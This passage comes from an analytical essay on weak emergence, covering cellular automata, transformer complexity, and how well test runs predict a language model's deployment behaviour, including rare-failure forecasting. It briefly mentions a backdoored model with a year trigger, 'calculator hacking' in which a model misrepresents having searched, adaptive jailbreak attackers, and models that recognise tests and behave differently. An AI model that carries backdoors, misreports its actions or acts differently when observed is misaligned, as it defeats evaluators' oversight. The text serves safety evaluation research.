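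A glider gun produces the same squares of cells over and over, so Hashlife can compute its state trillions of steps ahead with little work. In a chaotic pattern, squares seldom recur, and the bookkeeping can make Hashlife slower than an ordinary simulation.

It is not obvious whether running Hashlife still counts as simulation. Hashlife uses only the rule and the starting pattern, and all its stored results ultimately come from applying the rule to individual cells. Running it requires no insight into the pattern. But it may never produce the whole grid at step 500 on its way to step 1,000, whereas a simulation in Bedau's sense goes through every step. By that standard, Hashlife is a short cut when the pattern is repetitive and little more than an elaborate simulation when it is chaotic. Often one can't tell which it will be without running it.

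### Predictable at a coarser level

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld asked what happens if one accepts less detail than the exact state of a cell.

They took an elementary rule, A, and divided the row into blocks of N cells. They then chose a way, P, of turning each possible block into a single coarse cell, which usually throws a lot of information away. Finally they looked for a rule B for the coarse cells such that

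P(A^N(row)) = B(P(row))

for every starting row. On the left, one runs the original rule for N steps and then discards the detail. On the right, one discards the detail first and then runs B for a single step. If the two sides always agree, anyone who cares only about the coarse picture can run B and forget about A.

The agreement has to be exact, and a finite check can prove it. A block's state after N steps depends only on that block and the two beside it. With blocks of three cells, there are 512 combinations to check, and the result then holds for starting rows of any length. Bedau's macro-level laws, by contrast, rest on observing many runs.

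Rule 146, for example, produces a random-looking pattern, though nobody has proved it irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and treated each block as one coarse cell, which is alive only if all three of its cells are. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, under which a cell is alive only if it and both its neighbours were alive at the step before. A solid stretch of living coarse cells therefore loses one cell from each end at every coarse step. If a stretch of 300 living cells lines up with the blocks, it makes 100 coarse cells and will be gone after 50 coarse steps, or 150 steps of rule 146, whatever the other cells are doing.

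In a later paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a small part of the starting row for rule 146 in a way that never altered the coarse picture, even though the effects spread without limit in the detailed pattern. A system can thus be extremely sensitive to small changes and still have features that those changes never affect.

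Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and similar variants. Rule 154 is not one of the random-looking rules. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later searched for coarse versions that were themselves elementary rules, using blocks of up to seven cells. They estimate that the original brute-force method would have taken about 10^27 years for blocks of seven, but their algorithm ran on a laptop. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, none for the 16 rules that had failed before. They note that there is still no general method for proving that a rule has no coarse version at any block size, so the 16 may still have one.

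The figure of 240 can also make coarse-graining look more useful than it is, because some coarse versions are barely simpler than the original. One way to coarse-grain rule 110 uses blocks of six cells and merges only two of the 64 possible blocks, leaving 63 kinds of coarse cell. At the opposite extreme, another reduces rule 110 to rule 0, under which every cell dies at once. It counts a block of five cells as alive only if it has the sequence dead, alive, dead, alive, dead. Rule 110 never produces that sequence, so the coarse row is entirely dead after the first step.

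Israeli and Goldenfeld call the coarse behaviour trivial in this case, but it establishes that a certain sequence of cells will never appear after the start, whatever the starting row. This can be proved by checking the 128 rows of seven cells that could lead to the sequence, which takes a few minutes with pencil and paper, even though predicting a single cell under rule 110 is P-complete. Their general conclusion that an irreducible process can be predictable if one asks for less detail seems right, but the predictable features may not be the ones anybody wants to know about.

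### Disputes about what irreducibility shows

Tabatabaei Ghomi uses coarse-graining to argue that irreducibility rules out only predictions that hold in every case, over unlimited time or with perfect precision. This is supposed to leave Bedau with a dilemma. If he insists on perfect precision, every natural system is weakly emergent, since nobody can predict any of them perfectly. If he accepts less, irreducibility no longer guarantees that a system is unpredictable.

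The first half of the dilemma is a real problem for pinball machines and the weather, but less of one for cellular automata, where perfect precision is possible. The formula for rule 90 gives the exact state of any cell at step 1,000,000, so Bedau's definition does separate some systems of this kind from others. The second half of the dilemma seems correct, and Bedau could accept most of it, since he already allows rough forecasts based on macro-level laws.

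Hovda acknowledges that the amount of simulation a derivation needs may depend on the formal language and on how one counts. Reaching step 1,000 of rule 90 takes 1,000 steps if updating the whole row counts as one, and about a million if each cell counts separately. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that the measure partly reflects arbitrary choices. That is true of the raw numbers, but the rate of growth depends less on how one counts. The work needed to reach step t grows as t or t² by simulation, depending on the count, and as the logarithm of t by the formula. Any sensible way of counting will therefore favour the formula when t is large enough. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau calls Hovda's measure the most precise he knows of, but takes no position on whether it is the right one.

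Berenstain uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, to make her demand for compressibility objective. But by that measure, any state that the Game of Life reaches from a small starting pattern is highly compressible, because the program needs only the rule, the starting pattern and the number of steps. Bedau's 2-2 Life can turn 30 living cells into an ever larger expanse of slime, which would meet her condition no matter how patternless it looked. The condition mainly excludes cases where the starting grid is itself large and random.

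A time limit on the program would help. Thorén and Gerlee describe a related idea, Charles Bennett's proposal to measure an object's complexity by the running time of its shortest program rather than the program's length. An object with a short program that takes a very long time to run would count as complex, which is fairly close to what Bedau means by weakly emergent.

Other definitions of emergence require a short cut. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) requires at least a coarse description that is compressed and still predicts what the system will do. The shrinking stretches in rule 146 have such a description, so they meet this requirement and fail Bedau's. The two definitions are nearly opposite, so it matters which one someone means when they call a system's behaviour emergent.

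The last dispute is about whether irreducibility depends on the observer. According to *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers*, it depends on the observer's formal theory, but not on the choice of programming language or errors in observation. However, if the amount of irreducible information in a system grows quickly enough and without bound, its behaviour will eventually be emergent for every observer, whatever their theory. The paper proves that such systems exist by giving an evolutionary model and a network model. This doesn't show that rule 110 or the Game of Life is one of them.

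P-completeness avoids the problem in a different way. A program or theory can simply contain the right answer for one starting row, but P-completeness concerns all starting rows, and no finite list of answers covers them all. However, it doesn't settle whether any particular row has a short cut, and Bedau's claim about the R pentomino depends on that kind of question. Complexity theorems about transformers have the same limitation because they also concern whole classes of inputs.

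## Whether a language model's behaviour fits the definition

Premise 2 holds only if Bedau's terms apply to a language model and there is no short cut for predicting the model's behaviour.

### Bedau's terms applied to a language model

Most of the terms carry over fairly easily:

| Bedau's term | In the Game of Life | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Part | a cell | a unit of the network at one position in the text |
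| Microstate | alive or dead | the unit's activation, a number |
| Microdynamic | Conway's rule | the layer operations with the trained weights, and the procedure for drawing tokens |
| External conditions | the starting pattern | the prompt, random draws, tool results, messages from other agents |
| Macrostate | "the grid contains a glider" | "the reply is a refusal", "the task is finished" |

A model's weights belong to the rule, which Bedau calls the microdynamic, rather than to the system's parts, because Bedau's microstates change from step to step and the weights stay the same while the model runs. This makes the rule very long. The rule for Conway's Game of Life can be stated in two sentences and is the same for every cell, whereas each unit in a layer has its own weights. But Bedau sets no limit on the length of a microdynamic.

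Kolaitis and Sengupta note in their survey of formal results, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), that the forward pass is deterministic and only the draw of each token is random. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík identifies rounding as another source of variation. A computer that keeps about 16 digits gets 1 from (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 but 0 from 10^20 + (−10^20 + 1), because the 1 is lost to rounding when it is added to −10^20. Chips that add thousands of numbers in parallel don't always add them in the same order, so the same prompt can occasionally produce a different token even without random draws. In Bedau's scheme, such variations are also external conditions.

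The fit is poorer on locality. Bedau says that a part's next state usually depends on "nearby" parts. In Life, nothing can affect a cell 1,000 cells away in fewer than 1,000 steps. In a transformer, attention can carry information from one end of a text to the other in a single layer, even across 100,000 tokens. If any two connected units count as neighbours, a unit's neighbours include something at every earlier position. This lack of locality probably doesn't matter for premise 2, since one can apply a rule step by step whether or not it is local. But it rules out a direct copy of Hashlife, which depends on the limit on how fast effects can spread in Life.

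Some macrostates are also hard to define. A model can refuse a request in so many ways that no list of token sequences would cover them all. In a footnote, Bedau calls such macrostates "supple" and says their structural definition might be infinitely long. In practice, a person or another model decides whether a reply counts as a refusal.

A lie is harder to fit to the definition. Whether a statement is false depends on the world, and whether it is a lie also depends on what the model internally treats as true, if it treats anything that way. Two models could produce the same false sentence when only one of them is lying. So the macrostate "the model lied" includes facts about the world as well as the model's output and internal states.

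Agents raise a further problem because their external conditions react to them. If an agent sends an email, what it does next depends on the reply, and the reply depends on what the agent wrote, so nobody can list these inputs before the run. Including the recipient in the system does not solve this, because no one has a microdynamic for the recipient. An agent's behaviour can therefore be derived only once every input is given, which Bedau accepts for open systems in general.

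None of this seems serious enough to make the definition inapplicable. It works best for a model that answers a prompt without tools, and for macrostates that we can read from the text.

### Training and running are different derivations

People who call a model's abilities emergent often confuse two derivations. The first derives the trained model's abilities from the training set-up (the architecture, the data, the random initial weights and the procedure that adjusts them). The second derives what the model does from its finished weights and a prompt.

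In a derivation from the training set-up, the weights are the parts, because training changes them. The microdynamic is the procedure that adjusts them, and simulating means training the model. In a derivation from the finished weights, only the activations change, and simulating means running the model.

Either derivation could have a shortcut even if the other has none. Suppose a small network learned to add, and nobody could have foreseen that it would. Anyone who established this from its weights could then predict its answers with a calculator. The model with the year trigger is roughly the opposite case. The researchers knew more or less what it would do because they had trained it to do that, but they couldn't have worked it out from the weights.

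The argument about behavioural testing needs the derivation from finished weights. By the time anyone evaluates a model, its developer has already carried out the training, so it no longer matters much whether there was a way to skip it. (It matters a great deal to a developer who wants to forecast a model before paying for it.)

### Arguments that there is no short cut

Havlík applies Bedau's concept to neural networks more directly than anyone else discussed here. He argues that each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but that one can't derive the whole model's behaviour from the neurons analytically, or trace an ability back to the neurons responsible for it. He compares this to cellular automata, where one can find a later state only by simulation, and he cites Bedau's supercalculator. But he thinks "simulation" is a confusing word for networks and prefers "realisation" or "actualisation",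 because one can't infer the system's properties "except by making them occur".

The new word suits language models in one way. Running a copy of a model produces the same kind of output as the original, whereas simulating a storm produces no actual rain. Bedau had already allowed for this when he wrote that natural systems trivially simulate themselves.

Havlík's conclusion, though, is mainly about training. He says the only way to derive the abilities a network will acquire is to realise them gradually through learning. His most striking evidence is Summers and Dinneen's 2021 finding that changing a single initial weight by about 10^−10 can affect the result of training as much as choosing all the initial weights again at random. This suggests no one could calculate the finished weights without following the training exactly. It doesn't show that finished models are equally sensitive to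 small changes, and in some respects they aren't. Operators routinely round their weights to far fewer digits to save memory, usually with only a small loss in performance.

Another of his points does carry over to finished weights. If every layer only multiplied its input by a matrix, there would be an obvious short cut. Multiplying x by a matrix A and then by a matrix B gives

B(Ax) = (BA)x

so one could multiply the matrices together once and replace a hundred layers with a single one. Real networks prevent this by putting a non-linear operation between the matrices. A common one, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If a unit doubles its input and then applies ReLU, 3 becomes 6 but −3 becomes 0, and no single multiplier does both. One can still merge the matrices for any fixed choice of which units are at zero. But 1,000 units can be on or off in up to 2^1,000 combinations,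 about 10^301, and one generally finds out which combination applies by running the network.

A language model's nonlinearity rules out one short cut for predicting its behaviour, but doesn't show that there are no others. Spreading Life is also nonlinear, and its future is trivial to predict.

Worden's argument is explicitly about finished weights. The theory he has in mind is a huge catalogue of facts such as "the weight from unit 3478241 to unit 985635 is 0.95423", which he thinks one can use only by running the network. He insists that neither better engineers nor a superintelligence could overcome this limitation.

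His reason is that a theory deserves belief only if it accounts for more information than it contains, with both measured in bits. Maxwell's equations are short and account for a vast amount of data. Treated as a theory, a model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits, and a pass-or-fail test provides at most one. By this measure, it would take over a trillion tests to give anyone reason to believe the theory.

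But the developer can read the weights from a file, so they are not a conjecture that needs evidence. Nobody knows what follows from them, and finding out means working out their consequences. Worden's comparison with a multiplication program that is a huge table of stored answers has a similar weakness. Each entry in such a table is independent of the others. A model with 1.6 trillion bits of weights can't store a separate answer to each of the 10^50 possible ten-token prompts, so it has to handle vast numbers of prompts by shared means. People may not be able to find out what those means are, but the comparison assumes there are none.

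Worden also claims that one can't prove any general property of a network across a set of inputs, because a tiny change to the input might change the output completely. Taken literally, this is false. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how text-generating transformers block each position from attending to later ones. So we know, without running the model, that changing the tenth word of any text never affects the activations at the first nine. This fact is rather dull, like the fact about the sequence that rule 110 never produces, but it is a general property with a short proof. The claim would therefore have to be that no *interesting* property has a short proof. That is much harder to establish, and sensitivity to small changes is not enough to establish it, since rule 146 is extremely sensitive and still has a coarse pattern that one can predict exactly.

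A different kind of argument comes from Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. It relies on a comparison with expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s that applied IF-THEN rules collected from human specialists:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. There would then be a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input.
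3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. But expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So no such set of rules covers everything a language model can do.

Cheng concludes that the capabilities that make language models valuable are exactly the ones that human-readable rules can't capture. If rules could capture them, expert systems would have had them 40 years ago.

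The fourth step is the weak one. History shows that the rules people wrote down were not good enough, but not that no rules could be. People wrote those rules by interviewing experts, without a working language model to extract rules from. Cheng replies that the obstacle is one of principle, because rules are discrete while the quantities in a network are continuous and all depend on one another. But a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits and processes it by discrete rules. A person could in principle carry out every operation with pencil and paper, although they would understand little from doing so.

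Even if Cheng is right, the conclusion is about explanation, not derivation. A system can be easy to explain in Cheng's sense and still have no known short cut. Conway's rule describes what Life does on every grid, but people still have to run the R pentomino to see how it develops. A short cut could be a program that no human could follow, and Bedau would still count it. Cheng also cites a theorem from a 2025 paper, *The Limits of AI Explainability*, that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must be wrong on some inputs. This is a sounder version of the same idea. But a short cut has to be quicker than the model and need not be simpler, and one that sometimes fails may still be useful.

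There are good reasons to think that the obvious short cuts don't work and that a complete theory people could read is unlikely, but none of this work shows that a trained model's weights lack a short cut in Bedau's sense.

### Coarse descriptions of a network

Krakauer and colleagues are sceptical that language models are emergent, but they mean something nearly opposite to weak emergence. In a network, the coarse description they require would have to let one ignore details such as weights and activations. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

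- adding more components of the same kind produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description
- the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, into such an organisation
- the system forms compressed internal representations and makes use of them
- it finds a new set of basic elements with which to encode regularities
- what it acquires on one task helps it with different ones

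Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, complex behaviour comes from many simple components that follow simple rules, as with water molecules. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system such as a brain or an economy takes its structure from a complex environment. Language models are knowledge-in systems, because training adjusts each weight individually to fit an enormous amount of human text. They say that impressive behaviour is therefore not enough to show emergence in a language model, since training might have programmed it in. Researchers also have to look inside the model for the coarse variables.

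Their example of a possible case is OthelloGPT, a transformer that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Its activations contain a representation of the board. If the network uses this representation to choose its moves, one could predict a lot about its moves from the board alone. In the opening position, for instance, only 4 of the 60 empty squares are legal moves. Someone who knew that the network always plays legally could rule out the other 56 without running it.

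Krakauer and colleagues think the evidence for this is incomplete. They cite another study, which found that the apparent model of the board is really a large "bag of heuristics" and that there was only weak evidence that the representation causes the network's moves. They also quote researchers at Anthropic, who remarked that describing a model's mechanisms faithfully apparently requires an overwhelmingly large causal graph.

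Coarse variables of this kind would be a short cut to some of the model's behaviour, so these doubts support premise 2, if anything.

The idea of knowledge-in systems does, however, suggest a way to predict a language model's behaviour without using its weights. Because the model takes so much of its structure from human text, someone who knows the text can often guess what it will do. For example, we can predict how a current model will complete "The capital of France is" without running it. Bedau wouldn't count this as a short cut, because the prediction isn't derived from the micro facts. It is more like his macro-level laws, and it works only as far as the model resembles the text it learned from.

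### The depth of a forward pass

Complexity theory offers a more definite account of how much sequential work a transformer does. Its standard tool here is the circuit, a network of gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path through it, which is also the number of steps it needs when gates run in parallel wherever possible.

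TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input gets. The number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. TC0 lies within NC, the class of problems that many processors can solve very fast in parallel.

Kolaitis and Sengupta outline a proof that one forward pass of a transformer fits into TC0. The number of layers is fixed, so the whole circuit has fixed depth if each layer does. The main difficulty within a layer is attention, which averages over the whole text, but majority gates can compute such averages at a fixed depth. The proof assumes that the number of bits in each activation grows only as the logarithm of the input length. The attention used in practice also involves exponentials, which a circuit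 can only approximate, but according to *Let Me Think!* (2025) the error can be as small as 2^−p(n) for any polynomial p, where n is the input length.

Researchers believe that many simple-looking problems lie outside TC0, such as tracking the order of five cups through repeated swaps or deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. If they are right, no transformer can answer all such questions correctly in a single pass at every input length, whatever its weights.

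### Written reasoning

The limit applies only to a model that answers at once. If it first writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, each new token feeds into the next pass and the computation becomes deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much difference this makes for an input of length n:

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems that transformers can solve |
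|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | little or nothing more |
| About n | also every problem of the five-cups kind, but nothing that takes much more than n² steps |
| Up to a fixed power of n | exactly the problems in P |

To show that enough tokens reach all of P, they constructed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape and moves along it one square at a time. The transformer can't store the tape, so it writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find out what is on the current square, it does the following:

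1. It adds up all the moves so far, which gives the machine's current position.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the machine was in that position.
3. It reads off the symbol that the machine wrote then.

Attention can do each of these, so one forward pass is enough for one step of the machine. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly non-standard way of rescaling activations. Later results rely less on idealisations. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer whose numbers have a fixed precision can imitate any circuit with T gates if it writes T tokens of reasoning. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they write.

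A model can also add sequential steps without putting its reasoning into words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* illustrates the size of the difference with a 96-layer model. The model can process an existing text of 32,768 tokens in 96 sequential steps, because it handles all the positions at once. Writing a text of that length takes 96 steps per token, or 3,145,728 in total.

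This difference also allows a modest short cut that many language model providers already use. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those that agree with what it would have written. Each possible output is as likely as if the large model had worked alone, but the text is often produced two or three times faster. Like Hashlife on an irregular pattern, this falls somewhere between a short cut and a clever simulation, because the large model still performs its operations for every token, but no longer strictly in order.

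### What the theorems say about a trained model

Limits like the one on a single forward pass hold for all weights, so we know without testing that they apply to any trained model that meets the assumptions. If TC0 excludes the cup problem, a model that answers immediately will get it wrong for some sequence of swaps. But that sequence may be longer than any text the model can accept, because the theorem doesn't limit its length. The result also depends on unproved assumptions, since nobody has ruled out that TC0 and P are the same class.

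The positive results about written reasoning are weaker in this respect because they show only that suitable weights exist. With some weights, a transformer works through rule 110 or another P-complete problem, and predicting its final answer is then as hard as predicting rule 110. But someone constructed these weights for a proof, which doesn't show that training produces anything similar. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe connecting the formal results to real trained models as "a central challenge".

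Current models probably use some of this power. They solve long mathematical problems by writing out steps that depend on one another, and it is hard to see how they could do that if the steps made no difference. But a model can write a long chain of thought whose conclusion was settled at the start. The computation then looks deep, but someone might still predict the answer from the first few tokens.

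The theorems are also about the worst case. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* argues strongly for the importance of sequential computation, but it acknowledges that a fast parallel method may cover most of the cases that occur in practice, or give approximate answers that are good enough. The theorems also describe how difficulty grows as inputs get longer without limit, whereas a real model has a maximum input length, for example 256,000 tokens. They can't rule out a method that predicts such a model's behaviour a hundred times faster than running it, which would be very useful to anyone who evaluates models.

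Depth matters little for a single forward pass. There are perhaps a hundred layers, and a prediction that skipped half of them would save little time. The pass takes a lot of computation because each layer involves many operations. A useful short cut would need fewer operations, and membership in TC0 doesn't show whether such a short cut exists.

### One input, a range of inputs and all inputs

Premise 2 is most plausible when applied to the exact text a model will write, given the prompt and the random draws. If the reply is long and each step builds on the last, there is no known way to predict the exact text without doing essentially the same computation as the model. The lack of a known shortcut is the same sort of evidence that Bedau has for the R pentomino, but it is somewhat weaker here, because people have studied Life for over half a century and large language models for only a few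 years. It is therefore reasonable to conjecture, but not to assert, that exact replies are weakly emergent in Bedau's central sense.

People often care about something coarser than the exact text, though, such as whether the model refuses. Bedau treats these as separate properties, so there may be a short cut for deriving whether the model refuses even if there is none for deriving the wording. The probes that detected the year trigger suggest that activations can sometimes be used to predict roughly what a model will do before it writes anything. Such predictions are far from exact derivations, but they make premise 2 much less secure for coarse properties than for exact text.

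The definition fits awkwardly when the question is how often a model does something over a range of inputs. One could derive the exact frequency by running every input in the range with every possible random draw, but for any realistic range this would take far too long. Evaluators instead estimate the frequency from a sample, much as Bedau measured how often random grids produce a glider. In his terms, such an estimate is not a derivation. Even if the exact frequency has no short cut, sampling may not be the only way to estimate it, because an average can be easy to work out when the individual cases are not, as with Bedau's traffic jams. Researchers have begun to study whether one can estimate a model's frequencies from its weights without running it. That question is still open, and one can't answer it from the definition of weak emergence.

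The premise fails when the question is whether any input at all would make the model do a certain thing. Showing by simulation that none would means running every input. At a billion prompts per second, running the 10^50 prompts of ten tokens would take more than 10^23 times the age of the universe, and most prompts are much longer. Bedau's central case requires a feasible simulation, and here there isn't one. A well-founded "no" would have to come from a proof that covers all the inputs together, which is the kind of short cut that, according to premise 2, does not exist.

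## What test runs say about inputs that were not run

Suppose premise 2 is right, and the only way to find out what a model does with a given input is to run it. Each run then shows only what the model does given one prompt, one set of random draws and, for an agent, one series of responses from the outside world. Simulation in Bedau's sense has the same limit, since it gives the result only for the external conditions that went into it.

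A language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens (a page or two of text). Running a trillion of them would cover one part in 10^4,988. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^4,000 made sense, that would leave 10^1,000 to test.

Evaluators therefore have to infer what a model does on most inputs from the few they have run. They can estimate how often it fails from a random sample, because the accuracy of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of inputs it was drawn from.

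### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of the inputs it gets in use, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same source. The model passes each test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean record is unlikely. By the usual convention, the tester rejects any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline value is the solution of

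(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. (For 99% confidence it is about 4.6/n.)

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model a billion times, the tests are compatible with any number of failures from zero to 300,000. The tester would need three billion clean tests to lower the bound to one in a billion.

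The rule assumes nothing about how the model works, so it applies even to Worden's multiplication program, which looks up answers in a table of unrelated entries. If the tester picked the 120 test problems at random from the ones users will ask, the rule gives a 95% upper bound of 2.5% on the share of users' problems that the program gets wrong. Worden is still right that the tests don't show whether the program will get any particular untested problem right, or whether the whole table is correct.

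The rule assumes that the tests are independent and that the tester notices any failures. If a program generates 10,000 prompts from 50 templates, and the model treats all the prompts from one template alike, the tester has in effect run only 50 tests. If the grader misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The most troublesome assumption is that tests and uses come from the same distribution. Suppose one real request in 1,000 is of a kind that never appears in the tests. The model could fail on all of those requests, a million times in a billion uses, and no number of passed tests would reveal it. Attackers deliberately break the assumption by searching for prompts that work instead of drawing them at random. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests of that model, therefore includes tests with automated attackers that adapt their strategy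 to the model's answers. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt within a fixed budget. These tests simulate attacks more realistically, but their results depend on how good the attackers are.

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make tests resemble real use is to build them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI did this. The team took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After the new model's release, the team ran the same graders on its real conversations to check how accurate the forecasts had been.

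The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. Predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated strongly (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covered, the method was right 92% of the time, whereas predictions based on those prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

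However, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates barely changed. One forecast badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, and estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

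Even a perfect replay can miss failures that are too rare for the sample. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Outside evaluators also don't have OpenAI's conversations. When the team instead used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough to be useful to someone without access to the company's data.

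### Forecasting failures that never appeared in testing

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how likely a prompt was to produce a harmful reply. Two prompts may both get harmless replies even though the chance of a harmful one was 1 in 100 for the first prompt and 1 in a billion for the second. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance a prompt's elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures that never occurred in the tests.

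One can estimate the elicitation probability by sampling many replies to the same prompt. A cheaper way is to choose one specific harmful reply and calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities, which takes a single forward pass. The forecast then has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the proportion of prompts that score at least as high.
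3. Extend the line to smaller proportions, such as one prompt in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics people use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which produces a straight line.

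Here is a made-up example. A tester measures 1,000 prompts. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10^−6 and the highest is 10^−4. If the scores lie on a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, in this case two-thirds:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability that about one prompt will reach | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | measured |
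| 1,000 | 10^−4 | measured |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60 | forecast |

So a tester who has never seen a harmful reply can have good reason to expect a prompt that produces one fairly often.

Jones and colleagues tested Claude models with prompts that asked in various ways for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

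A model can be risky even if no single prompt is especially dangerous. If each of 500,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^500,000, or more than 99%.

Jones and colleagues point out most of the method's limits themselves. A line fitted through ten points is sensitive to which prompts were sampled. They never forecast more than about three orders of magnitude ahead, whereas a popular model answers billions of requests a day. They again assume that the tests and the uses come from the same distribution.

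Later work suggests that the straight line can fail even when this assumption holds. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to eleven language models, using WildChat prompts marked as toxic. The score was the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models, which is more dangerous than a forecast that is too high.

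They trace the error to several sources. Sampling noise usually makes the forecast too high. If the true relationship is curved, the forecast can be off in either direction. The forecast comes out too low when a risky kind of prompt is common enough to turn up in deployment but too rare to appear in the tests, because the line is then fitted only to the other prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum trained models to make the forecast more accurate, using its error as a training signal. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error on new prompts about 60-fold. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so the method may not work as well on frontier models. Still, the result means that developers can make a model's rare failures easier to predict.

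Other researchers make rare failures more common during testing, then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples replies from a second, unsafe model that readily produces harmful ones. It weights each reply by the tested model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe model's probability. If the unsafe model writes a certain reply with probability 1 in 10 and the tested model with probability 1 in 100,000, the reply counts as one ten-thousandth of a case. For a given prompt, this method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling requires.

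Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, approach a rare event in stages. They find the worst tenth of a sample, say, search near those prompts for worse ones, take the worst tenth again, and multiply the proportions. Three such stages reach events with a probability of 1 in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 runs to estimate how often a model produces absurdly long replies, and they used only prompts and replies. But their prompts come from random points in another model's token space, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in deployment. The probabilities changed substantially when they used a different distribution of prompts. (There are also attempts to estimate rare outputs from a model's weights instead of from samples.)

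### Models that recognise tests

Models can often detect whether they are being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even a large and careful sample of test runs may provide little evidence of how it behaves in use.

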